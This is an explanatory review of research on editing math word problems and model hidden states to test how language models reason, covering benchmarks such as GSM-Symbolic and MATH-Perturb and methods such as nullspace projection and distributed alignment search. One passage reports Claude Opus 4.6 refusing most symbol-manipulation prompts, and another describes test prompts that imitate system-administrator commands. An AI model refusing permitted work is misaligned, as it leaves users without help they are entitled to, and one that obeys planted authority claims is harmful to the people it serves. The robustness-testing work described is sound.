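δ = ½ [ (P(g) − P'(g)) / P'(g) + (P'(g') − P(g')) / P(g') ]

Suppose that changing 12 + 13 to 12 + 20 lowers the probability of "25" from 0.4 to 0.1 and raises the probability of "32" from 0.02 to 0.3. The two terms are 3 and 14, and δ is 8.5. This measure has no upper limit and can be very large for small changes in probability. If the probability of "32" rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, the second term would be 99, although the model would still almost never answer "32".

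### Thirteen GPT models

The problems came from three existing collections. Stolfo and colleagues extracted 437 templates with two operands and 307 with three, and turned each question into a statement that breaks off just before the answer, such as "the number of trees that he will have is". They measured the probability each model gave to each number from 1 to 300 as the next token. They generated 500 pairs of problems per template for most models and 20 for the largest. The thirteen models were five versions of GPT-2, four models from the research group EleutherAI with 1.3 to 20 billion parameters, and four versions of GPT-3. OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens, so the GPT-3 figures for confidence are approximate.

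The two measures gave different results for the larger EleutherAI models. Measured by relative change in confidence, the total effect of the operands was 30 times the direct effect in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 1,000 times in GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Measured by change in prediction, the two effects were almost equal. These models shifted probability towards the new result, but their top answer changed about as often when the result stayed the same as when it changed.

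Only the largest GPT-3 models responded in clearly different ways to the two kinds of edit. For Davinci-003, the best of them, Stolfo and colleagues report a difference of 84 percent between the total and direct effects of the operands, and 76 percent for the text. The model's answer changed after 17 percent of the operand edits that preserved the result.

Neither size nor instruction tuning fully explains this. In Meta's LLaMA models, the gap between the effects grew with size, but the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had a gap of 9.0 points, while the larger GPT-NeoX had a gap of only 5.2. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of the same LLaMA, had a gap of 9.5 points. Its direct and total effects were both smaller than LLaMA's.

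With three operands, Davinci-003's direct effect rose from 0.17 to 0.87, so it changed its answer after 87 percent of the edits that should have made no difference. Stolfo and colleagues call this brittleness, which fairly describes the behaviour. But it isn't good evidence that the model relied on familiar numbers, because poor arithmetic has the same effect. A model that is often off by one or two when adding 12, 13 and 14 will also give different answers to problems with the same correct answer. The test also required the answer as the next token, so the models couldn't write out intermediate steps, as current models usually do.

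Two checks suggest that the effects measure something about problem-solving. When Stolfo and colleagues deleted the question from each problem, the total and direct effects became roughly equal, as they should for a model that is guessing. Across templates, accuracy correlated positively with the total effects (0.24 for operands and 0.49 for text) and negatively with the direct effects (−0.26 and −0.36). These correlations are modest, so measuring the effects cannot replace checking the answers.

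### New numbers in old problems

Later benchmarks mostly report accuracy before and after an edit. The best known is GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh and colleagues built it by turning 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems, into templates and generating 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found lower accuracy on the variants than on the originals, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. A model that saw the originals in training could do well on them from memory, and new numbers remove that advantage.

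Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of these models again and found much weaker evidence. They fitted a statistical model in which the log-odds of a correct answer are

a + b · variant + u

where "variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, and u allows some templates to be harder than others. The coefficient b was significantly different from zero for only 8 of the 20 models.

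The new versions also contained larger numbers, although GSM-Symbolic had said that the range didn't increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem. The total is about 2.2 for 12 and 13, and about 4.2 for 120 and 130. When they added this total to the equation, the effect of the variants was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

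The remaining drops had several likely causes. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the drop disappeared when the model could write Python code to do the calculation, which points to weak arithmetic. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the drop appeared only with the original prompt, and Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data.

This reanalysis shows that changing a problem's numbers can alter both how familiar the problem is and how hard its arithmetic is, and that accuracy depends on both. It doesn't show that the other twelve models were unaffected, since 100 templates may be too few to detect a moderate drop. It also covers only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, none of them recent.

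*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) describes a design that keeps the structure of each problem, changes its numbers and recomputes the answer. It applies this to problems that a model originally solved, so it needs a control for problems solved by chance. If a model has an 80 percent chance of solving each of 1,000 problems, it will solve about 800. It will then solve only about 640 equally difficult variants of those 800, so its accuracy will seem to fall from 100 to 80 percent even though its ability hasn't changed. Testing the 800 unedited problems a second time would show a similar drop.

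### When the old method stops working

In the tree problem, a model that has learned to add can handle any new numbers. If an edit turned the addition into a subtraction, the model would also need to notice that the operation had changed. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this difference. Twelve doctoral students made simple and hard edits to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems. A simple edit lets the solver reuse the original method, and a hard edit makes that method fail. Both kinds of edit are as small as possible and change the answer.

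The accuracies of five of the eighteen models, in percent, were as follows.

| Model | Original problems | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Most models lost little accuracy on the simple edits, but MetaMath-13B had clearly memorised problems from MATH's training set. The edits cut its accuracy on training-set problems from 32.3 to 7.3 percent, while its accuracy on test-set problems was 5.2 percent before the edits and 7.8 percent after.

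Every model did worse on the hard edits, but those problems are also more difficult, so the drop alone doesn't show that a model was still using the old method. To check, Huang and colleagues read the incorrect solutions. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The edited version gives the three an order and requires the first to sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second person must now be in the middle, so the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts, and in some of the others it reduced the problem to the original and answered 1/12.

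By this kind of inspection, Huang and colleagues attributed about 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or questions. They looked at 20 errors, so the percentages are rough. Comparing the answers automatically would not have detected much of this, because for most models fewer than 10 percent of the wrong answers were the same as the original problem's answer.

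Giving models the original problem and its solution as an example helped nearly all of them with the simple edits. With the hard edits, it corrected 24 to 40 percent of the large commercial models' errors but caused new errors on problems they had previously solved. For most models, the net gain was under 5 points.

### Edits that should make no difference

An invariance test normally applies an edit at one strength. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) varied the strength over five levels, using the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Six families of edits should preserve the answer. A seventh makes the problem unanswerable, and the model should say that it is. Automatic checks, including some by a language model, rejected about a fifth of the candidate tests and left 4,473.

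The next table gives percentage scores for some of the families. Golsefid weighted each edited test by how much of the text had changed.

| Edit | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
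| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |
| Unanswerable problem | 69.5 | 66.2 | 70.9 | 76.8 |

The two stronger models were hardly affected by paraphrases, noise or irrelevant sentences, and would have looked almost perfectly robust if Golsefid had tested only those edits. On unanswerable problems, all four models identified missing essential information in 92 to 95 percent of cases. But when a problem rested on an impossible premise, so that the correct response changed from calculating an answer to flagging the premise, the three commercial models flagged it in only 7 or 8 percent of cases and otherwise did the arithmetic.

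Some of these scores depend on debatable decisions. The strongest conflicting instructions imitate commands from a system administrator, and one could argue that a model should obey them, but Golsefid still counts the original answer as correct. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses to the unanswerable problems, including its own, and Golsefid recommends comparing such judgements with human ones.

Models scored much lower on problems of this kind in *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a Bangla benchmark that follows GSM-Plus, an English benchmark with eight types of edit. On "critical thinking" edits, which in GSM-Plus remove a statement that the solver needs, scores ranged from 6.6 percent for Qwen3-32B to 31.8 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. By comparison, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 89.8 percent on edits that test understanding of the problem, and the top models scored above 85 percent when the numbers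 changed. The models, language and scoring all differ from Golsefid's, so it is hard to say which explains the gap from the 92 to 95 percent in English.

More capable models from spring 2026 cope with much stranger edits. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies thirteen transformations to competition mathematics, many of which scramble the text's layout or encoding. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3 percent of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent. Gemini still scored only 65 percent when the text of a problem snaked back and forth vertically, compared with 99 percent when it snaked horizontally.

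Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, mainly because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. A refusal counts as a wrong answer but is poor evidence of how the model solves mathematics problems. All the models tested did relatively well when the edits only substituted words.

Small average losses can also hide changes in individual answers. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and rewording them makes it lose five correct answers and gain five others, its accuracy is still 80 percent although at least ten answers have changed. *perturber* (2026) documents this problem on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It edits the questions but not the answer choices, making changes that a real user might make by accident. A separate language model judged each edited question equivalent to the original, yet some edits turned a right answer into a wrong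 one. These examples were selected, so they show that such changes occur but not how often.

### One edit, several changes

The main limit of all these experiments is that an edit to the text rarely changes only one property. When Stolfo and colleagues replace the T-shirts with a fairground ride, they keep the operation and the numbers but change the vocabulary, the sentence structure and the way the story presents the multiplication. If the model's answer changes, the experiment can't show which of these changes caused it. Even 12 + 13 and 10 + 15 differ in difficulty as well as operands, since most people would find 10 + 15 easier.

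Changing one word can require changing others to keep a sentence grammatical. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) changes the gender or number of one noun in ordinary Spanish sentences. In "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code"), making the programmer a woman requires "La programadora talentosa". The article and adjective change with the noun, but the "el" before "código" stays the same. Their algorithm uses the sentence's grammatical structure to find the words that depend on the noun and puts them in the right forms.

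A native speaker checked 100 of the edited sentences and found that 73 were correct. If the other 27 edits failed to create the intended contrast, a perfect model could score as low as 73 percent. Some correct edits also produce implausible sentences. Changing "mujer" to "hombre" in a sentence about a woman giving birth to six babies produces a grammatical sentence, but a surprising output might be due to the biology rather than the grammar.

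Many nouns can't be edited this way. "Puente" ("bridge") is always masculine, so a researcher can change the gender only by choosing another noun, which also changes the meaning. Amini and colleagues therefore restricted the gender experiments to nouns for people and animals.

The alternative is to write sentences from a fixed template and vary one slot. This gives the experimenter much more control, but over a narrow range of sentences. To compare the approaches, Amini and colleagues estimated the average effect of gender on the hidden state of a noun:

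average over sentences of [ h(masculine version) − h(feminine version) ]

The estimates from two collections of natural sentences were very similar to each other but very different from the estimate from template sentences. An effect measured on templates may therefore not hold for ordinary text.

The edited sentences also exposed a weakness in ordinary probing. Probes that predicted gender from a representation of the whole sentence were more than 90 percent accurate on the original data. When Amini and colleagues added the edited version of each sentence, accuracy fell to around 60 percent, close to chance. In the original data, the probes could use other words that tend to accompany masculine or feminine nouns. Those words no longer helped once each context appeared with both genders.

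The problem with paraphrasing is different. It is hard to tell whether two texts mean the same thing, and the number of changed words is a poor guide. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) includes pairs in which changing one word turns a question about cats' hunting behaviour into one about their sleeping behaviour. Automatic similarity scores are more sophisticated, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a model will treat two versions alike.

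*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies language models that grade the output of other models. With a fixed prompt, their verdicts had an agreement of κ = 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With paraphrased prompts, κ fell to 0.24, although the similarity between the prompts was above 0.93. The paper attributes the drop to models responding to emphasis, formality and implication as well as to literal content. Responding to these is often useful in conversation, where "Is this answer acceptable?" and "Is there anything wrong with this answer?" invite different degrees of scrutiny. If the explanation is right, the paraphrases changed more than surface form, and some of the disagreement comes from real differences between the prompts.

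The same mixture appears inside the model. Eliasof (November 2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, studied multiple-choice prompts by measuring how the hidden states at different token positions vary together. One experiment compared rewrites that preserved the meaning with edits that changed it. The meaning-changing edits altered the relations between the answer options in the late layers more than a superficial control did. But the meaning-preserving rewrites also had large effects, sometimes larger than those of the meaning-changing edits. How far an edit moves the hidden states therefore doesn't measure how much it changes the meaning. Eliasof concludes that the comparison doesn't isolate meaning, because the edits change content and wording together.

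A stricter experiment had the opposite result. It started from prompts such as "Alice is left of Bob. Who is on the left?" One edit replaced "left of" with "right of", which changed the correct answer to Bob. The other changed the names to Clara and David. Eliasof kept only cases where all versions had the same number of tokens, which left 30 for one model and 20 for the other. In both models, reversing the relation changed the late-layer geometry more than renaming the people did.

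Matching the token counts makes this a better test, but the measure is biased towards the reversal. It compares how the context varies with the correct option and with the wrong one, and the reversal swaps which option is correct. Part of the measured change comes from that relabelling and would occur even if the hidden states stayed the same.

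## Experiments that edit the hidden state

Changing a word in a sentence usually changes several properties at once. Researchers edit the hidden state to try to change only one. The text stays the same, so no articles or adjectives need adjusting. But the property is harder to locate than a word, because a hidden state is a list of hundreds of unlabelled numbers, and the experimenter has to find which combination of them encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. The methods differ mainly in how they look for this combination and what they do with it.

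### Erasing a property

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, which removes everything that a linear probe could use to predict a property. They designed it for fairness, to stop classifiers from relying on attributes such as gender, but it suits causal probing just as well. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states. Its weights form a vector, w.
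2. Subtract from every hidden state its component in the direction of w: h' = h − (w·h / w·w) w.
3. Train a new probe on the edited states and repeat, until no probe does better than always guessing the most common value.

Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers, that the probe's weights are w = (0.6, 0.8), and that the state for a plural subject is h = (2, 1). Then w·h = 2 and w·w = 1, so the edited state is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's weighted sum for this state is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The edit makes the sum 0 for every other state too, so the probe can no longer distinguish singular from plural.

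All the edited states now lie on a single line. If the singular ones tend to be near one end and the plural ones near the other, a second probe can still separate them, so the algorithm repeats. In two dimensions, a second projection would move every state to the origin and erase all the information the states held. The standard version of BERT has 768 dimensions, so it can lose a few dozen and still work, but the lost information adds up with each projection.

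The guarantee covers only linear probes. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on vectors for the 7,500 English words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent, which is about chance, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 percent. The later layers of a language model are not linear either, so they may still be able to use a property that has been "erased" in this sense.

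*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) later found that a single projection, based on group averages, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of projection did, and changed the similarities between other words less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) finds the directions to remove from the gradients of a nonlinear probe rather than a linear one.

### What BERT loses

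If a model uses a word's part of speech to predict the word, erasing that information from its hidden states should make its predictions worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT this way, erasing one property at a time from the final hidden states and measuring how often BERT still predicted the right word.

Two controls tested for other possible causes of a drop in accuracy. The first removed an equal number of random directions, to check whether any loss of dimensions would do the same damage. The second gave the true label back to the model as an extra 32 numbers, retrained the output step, and checked whether accuracy recovered, to test whether the projection had removed other information along with the property.

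The next table gives their results for masked words, in percent. Before any edit, BERT predicted about 57 percent of these words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (41 labels) | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 20.5 |
| Detailed part of speech (45) | 78.3 | 675 | 24.7 | 6.0 | 59.5 |
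| Coarse part of speech (12) | 84.4 | 240 | 54.6 | 33.3 | 66.5 |
| Type of named entity (19) | 90.7 | 95 | 56.9 | 48.4 | 60.4 |
| Start of a phrase (2) | 85.5 | 35 | 57.5 | 56.9 | 61.0 |
| End of a phrase (2) | 83.2 | 52 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 60.8 |

Coarse part of speech is the clearest case of a property that BERT uses. Removing the 240 directions that encode it lowered BERT's performance by 24 points, while removing 240 random directions lowered it by about 2. A probe could read phrase boundaries with more than 83 percent accuracy, yet erasing them barely affected performance, at least at the final layer.

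The results for grammatical role show how the method can fail. The algorithm removed 820 directions from a state that has only 768, so nothing was left, and removing random directions did exactly as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues left the words visible instead of masking them, erasing grammatical role reduced accuracy from 94.1 to 7.1 percent, while random removal reduced it to 12.3 percent. They conclude that grammatical role is important for word prediction. It may be, but a five-point difference between two models that have lost most of their accuracy is weak evidence.

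The label control is also hard to interpret for masked words. Restoring the coarse part of speech raised BERT's accuracy to 66.5 percent, well above where it started. The label gives the model information about the masked word, so some of the recovery may come from compensating for other information that the projection removed.

Erasing coarse part of speech cut BERT's accuracy from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions and from 82 to 17 percent on determiners, such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. This difference makes sense because there are only a handful of determiners, so knowing that the missing word is one nearly settles which word it is, while knowing that it's a noun leaves thousands of candidates. In some sentences, the model replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

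Elazar and colleagues then erased coarse part-of-speech information at earlier layers and trained new probes on the layers that followed. For visible words, the later layers recovered most of this information. The new probes scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual after erasure in one of the first seven layers, compared with 17 to 46 points lower after erasure in a higher layer. The later layers could probably reconstruct the part of speech from whatever information still identified the word. For masked words, which BERT has to infer from context, the later layers recovered much less after erasure at the second layer. Probes on those layers scored between 33 and 42 percent, while always guessing the most common label scores 32 percent.

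Erasing a property early can leave the output unchanged even if the output depends on that property, because the model may rebuild it before using it.

### Following a subject's number through the layers

Word prediction draws on many properties at once, so Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, chose a task that requires grammatical number. The model must pick "goes" or "go" in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies". Using natural sentences from Wikipedia, they erased number from BERT's hidden states with nullspace projection, either at the subject or at the masked verb. The table gives the resulting drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

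| Layer of the edit | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number erased at the subject | 32 | 29 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number erased at the masked verb | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

From the first layer up, removing the same number of random directions lowered the score by at most one point. Information about the subject's number evidently moves from the subject to the verb, and by the ninth layer the verb no longer depends on the subject's hidden state. In the last four layers, a probe can still read the number from that hidden state with almost no error, but erasing it there has no effect.

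At layer 8, erasing number at either position lowers accuracy by 4 points or less. BERT must still use the number at that layer, since erasing it at the verb three layers later again lowers accuracy substantially, so there is probably more than one copy. To trace how the information travels, Lasri and colleagues blocked parts of BERT's self-attention. Blocking the verb's access to the subject over a range of layers reduced accuracy by only about 10 points, whereas blocking every word's access to the subject reduced it by up to 40. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words.

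They also found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Projections trained on verbs did no harm when applied at the subject, and projections trained on nouns did almost none at the verb. An experimenter who trained a probe on the wrong kind of word would have erased a property the probe could read, seen no effect, and wrongly concluded that BERT doesn't use number.

Even a clean removal result can show only that the model needs the subject's number, not that it would respond correctly if the number were changed. The task graph for agreement gives the correct verb for a singular or plural subject, but none for a subject that is neither.

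### Pushing a state across the boundary

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, turned nullspace projection into a method for changing a property's value, which they called AlterRep. It starts with the same series of probes, but it keeps the components that those probes use and reverses them where necessary:

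h' = h_N + α Σ ± h_w

Here h_w is the component of the hidden state along one probe's direction, and h_N is what remains after removing all such components. The experimenter chooses each plus or minus sign so that every probe outputs the desired value. The constant α sets the strength of the edit. If α is 1 and a component has the wrong sign, the edit reflects the state across that probe's boundary.

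Ravfogel and colleagues applied this to relative clauses. In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", the words "the officers love" form a relative clause. The masked verb lies outside it and should agree with "skater", so "is" is correct. If the verb were inside the clause, it would agree with "officers". They edited the hidden state at the masked position to encode "inside a relative clause" and, separately, "outside", and measured the wrong verb's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are".

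A careful choice of training data kept grammatical number out of the edit. The probes' training sentences had only past-tense verbs, such as "loved", which has the same form whether the subject is one officer or several. The probes could therefore learn about clause boundaries but hardly anything about the number of the verb.

Without edits, BERT assigned the wrong verb an average probability of 8 percent. The "inside" edit raised this probability by up to 14 percentage points, at the seventh of BERT's twelve layers. The "outside" edit lowered it by at most 2 points, at the sixth layer, though there was little room for improvement. Among sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, this edit lowered the probability by up to 16 points. Neither edit had a significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence contained no relative clause, and random directions produced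 no such pattern.

The edits shifted BERT's verb predictions in the direction that English grammar predicts, which is better evidence than removal could give. BERT also seems to encode relative clauses in a fairly general way, because probes trained on one type of clause produced similar but smaller effects on other types. But the probability of "are" rose only to about 22 percent. It should have risen to around 90 percent if BERT relied entirely on this encoding to find the subject and the edit changed it perfectly. BERT may combine the encoding with other information about sentence structure, or the edit may have changed only part of the encoding.

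Probes detected clause membership accurately in every layer, but edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers, from the fifth to the eighth. This again suggests that a model does not use information everywhere a probe can read it. Ravfogel and colleagues are cautious about the failures in other layers, however, because later nonlinear layers could transform a linear edit in unexpected ways.

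### Changing the parse of an ambiguous sentence

AlterRep requires linear probes. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used a method that works with any probe that has a gradient. They fixed the probe and the language model and adjusted the hidden states themselves, in small steps, until the probe's output matched the value they wanted. In its simplest form, each step is

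h ← h − η ∇L(f(h), p)

where f is the probe, p is the desired value, L measures how far the probe's output is from p, and η is the size of the step.

The edits changed how the hidden state represented a sentence's parse, meaning its grammatical structure. "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling" has two possible parses. The missing word is "were" if she saw both of them falling, and "was" if she saw the boy and, separately, the dog was falling. An edit towards either parse corresponds to a legitimate interpretation of the same text, which avoids the problem of combinations that never occur.

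Tucker and colleagues compared two ways of representing a parse tree. One type of probe estimated each word's depth in the tree, and another estimated the number of links between each pair of words. Both were accurate. Edits made with the distance probes shifted BERT's choice of verb towards the intended reading, but those made with the depth probe had no consistent effect. With the most powerful distance probe, editing towards the plural reading in layers 6 to 14 of 24 significantly raised the probability of plural verbs. A second set of ambiguous sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet [MASK] ran", gave similar results.

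The more complex distance probes also worked better than the linear one. This goes against the advice to keep probes simple so that they can't learn the task themselves. Here the model's output provided a check, since edits made with a probe that had learned something the model doesn't use should leave the output unchanged.

That is roughly what happened with a version of BERT that other researchers had trained further to answer questions. This model should give different answers under the two parses of "The girl saw the boy with the telescope" when asked who had the telescope. The probes read its hidden states well and the edits changed their readings as intended, but the answers hardly changed. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't use syntax in these tasks, but admit that they can't prove it. Gradient descent can also find edits that alter little besides the probe's reading,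 so the answers could have stayed the same because the edits never changed the model's own encoding of the parse.

### Swapping parts of two hidden states

These methods all need a probe to choose the new value, whereas an interchange intervention takes it from another input. The experimenter runs the model on a base sentence, "The boy with the keys", and a source sentence, "The boys with the keys", then copies part of the source's hidden state into the base's. If the copied part encodes the subject's number and the model uses it, the model should continue the base sentence with "open" rather than "opens".

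The toy state from the first example shows how the edits differ. Suppose the source sentence's component along w is −1.

| Edit | Component along w | Edited state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | (2, 1) |
| Nullspace projection | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Interchange | −1 | (0.2, −1.4) |
| AlterRep, α = 1 | −2 | (−0.4, −2.2) |
| AlterRep, α = 4 | −8 | (−4, −7) |

Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4 in their main experiments, so their edits moved states a long way. An interchange uses a value that the model produced for some sentence, though its combination with the rest of the base state may still be new.

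The remaining question is which part to copy. Early studies copied whole neurons, meaning individual numbers in the state. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network how this can fail. The network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It first rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

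h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. This is correct for all four inputs.

Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). If h₁ held the first input, copying it from the source would turn the base into (1, 1) and the answer into "true". But the copied value is 0.60 and the base's own h₂ is 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the answer is still "false". An experimenter who looked only at single neurons would conclude that the network doesn't keep track of its two inputs separately. Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees separates the inputs again. Copying the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer "true".

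Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search or DAS, learns the rotation:

1. Choose pairs of base and source inputs, and use the causal graph to work out what the answer should be after each swap.
2. Rotate both hidden states, copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate the result back.
3. Run the remaining layers, compare the output with the answer from step 1, and adjust the rotation to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.

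For a property with two values, one direction may be enough. If a is a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction, the edited state is

h_base + [(h_source − h_base)·a] a

In the original method, the experimenter must find by trial and error how many coordinates to copy. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), the algorithm also learns this number. The formulation in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows any learnable, invertible transformation and reserves some coordinates for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

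Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that had learned the formula (w = x) = (y = z), which is true when two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. They found directions for "w equals x" and "y equals z", and every swap along them had the predicted effect. In a second task, they tested a language model that had learned through BERT-style fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for "the first word entails the second".

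But that subspace, unlike the equality network's variables, could be split further into one part for each word's identity. Copying both words' identities from another sentence also copies the relation between them, even if the model hasn't yet computed it. A perfect score therefore doesn't establish which property a subspace encodes, and it took a further experiment to tell whether this one encoded the relation or the identities of the two words.

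### Twenty-nine grammatical tasks

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of choosing a direction, testing each on the same 29 tasks. Almost all the tasks were adapted from existing tests of English grammar. In one, which is very close to the agreement example, "The author near the senators" should lead to "is", and "The authors near the senators" to "are". For each task, the researchers chose directions using 400 training examples, swapped the component in each direction between paired sentences, and measured the effect on 100 new examples. They tested nine models from the openly available Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

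The effect of the swap was measured as a log odds-ratio, which is 0 if the odds don't change. If the swap changes the odds of "is" against "are" from 9:1 to 1:9, the odds have changed by a factor of 81, and the natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4.

DAS has an unfair advantage here because it is the only method trained to change the model's output. To measure this advantage, Arora and colleagues built control tasks with arbitrary answers. For example, the swap had to produce "dog" and "give" instead of "he" and "she". No model has a grammatical mechanism for that, so the researchers subtracted each method's effect on the control task from its effect on the real one. The results for the largest model were as follows.

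| Method | Direction that it chooses | Effect | Effect after subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | the one that best produces the desired output | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | the probe's weights | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | from one class's average state to the other's | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | between the centres of two unlabelled clusters | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Principal component | the one in which the states vary most | 1.81 | 1.50 |
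| Linear discriminant analysis | difference in means, adjusted for the spread of the states | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | none in particular | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect on every model, but the linear probe did better than DAS after the correction in models with 160 million parameters or more. DAS also found effects in untrained models, so a large effect from DAS is poor evidence on its own that a model already had a mechanism for the task. The probe's result is stronger evidence, because its direction was not trained to change the model's behaviour. The directions that probes find do often influence behaviour, at least for simple contrasts in grammar.

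Arora and colleagues also traced two harder tasks through the one-billion-parameter model. In one, the word "No" in "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" makes it acceptable to continue with "any". Information about the negation moves first to "that", then to "has", then to the main verb, where the model uses it. Lasri and colleagues found a similarly indirect route for number in BERT. In Arora and colleagues' model, the information went almost directly from "No" to the main verb early in training, and the intermediate stops appeared abruptly over the next few thousand training steps.

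### Damage that spreads

In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) argue that the linear search in methods like DAS can miss properties that the model encodes nonlinearly, but that a more flexible search is even more likely to find mechanisms that aren't there. They instead teach a model one false fact and look at what else changes, which doesn't require searching for a direction.

For example, they fine-tune a model on a single sentence until it prefers "A glam quacks" to "A duck quacks", which usually takes one to five training steps. Then they test how far the preference for "glam" has spread to other sentences with "duck". If the model distinguishes the bird from the verb "to duck", the preference should spread mostly to other sentences about birds. They measure the spread with a log odds-ratio much like that of Arora and colleagues. If the probability of "glam" in a new sentence rises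 from 0.001 to 0.02 and that of "duck" falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the ratio is 20 × 2 = 40, and its logarithm is about 3.7.

One experiment removed the ending "-er" from words like "taller", where it marks a comparison, and words like "teacher", where it marks a person who does something. In a trained model, RoBERTa-large, damage to one type of "-er" word spread to other words of that type (1.73 on average) and hardly at all to words of the other type (0.003). In an untrained copy, it spread only between words that shared a token. Another experiment, on Pythia, corrupted sentences such as "I know who the man liked", where "who" stands for the missing object of "liked". The damage spread to other constructions with a missing object, such as relative clauses, and much less to nearly identical sentences without one. This difference appeared after roughly the first thousand training steps.

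The method finds almost nothing in untrained models, which is an advantage over DAS, but it isn't more sensitive in every respect. For the "-er" words, simply comparing hidden states at the best layer separated the two types better than the spread of damage did in all five models, though not when the comparison was restricted to single-token words.

The larger difficulty is that fine-tuning changes the model's weights, not its hidden state, so the experimenter never sets a property to a new value. The spread of damage shows that the model learns about two sentences together, but not where it encodes what they have in common, or what it would do if that encoding changed. Rozner and Shain acknowledge these limits and suggest that their method could be a first guide to where an intervention might work.

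### Readable from the start

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) asked when during training a direction that a probe can read becomes one that can change the output. Xun tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four types of task. At each point, Xun trained a linear probe to read a target variable, added a vector of length 1 in the probe's direction to the hidden state, and compared the effect on the answer with that of random vectors of the same length.

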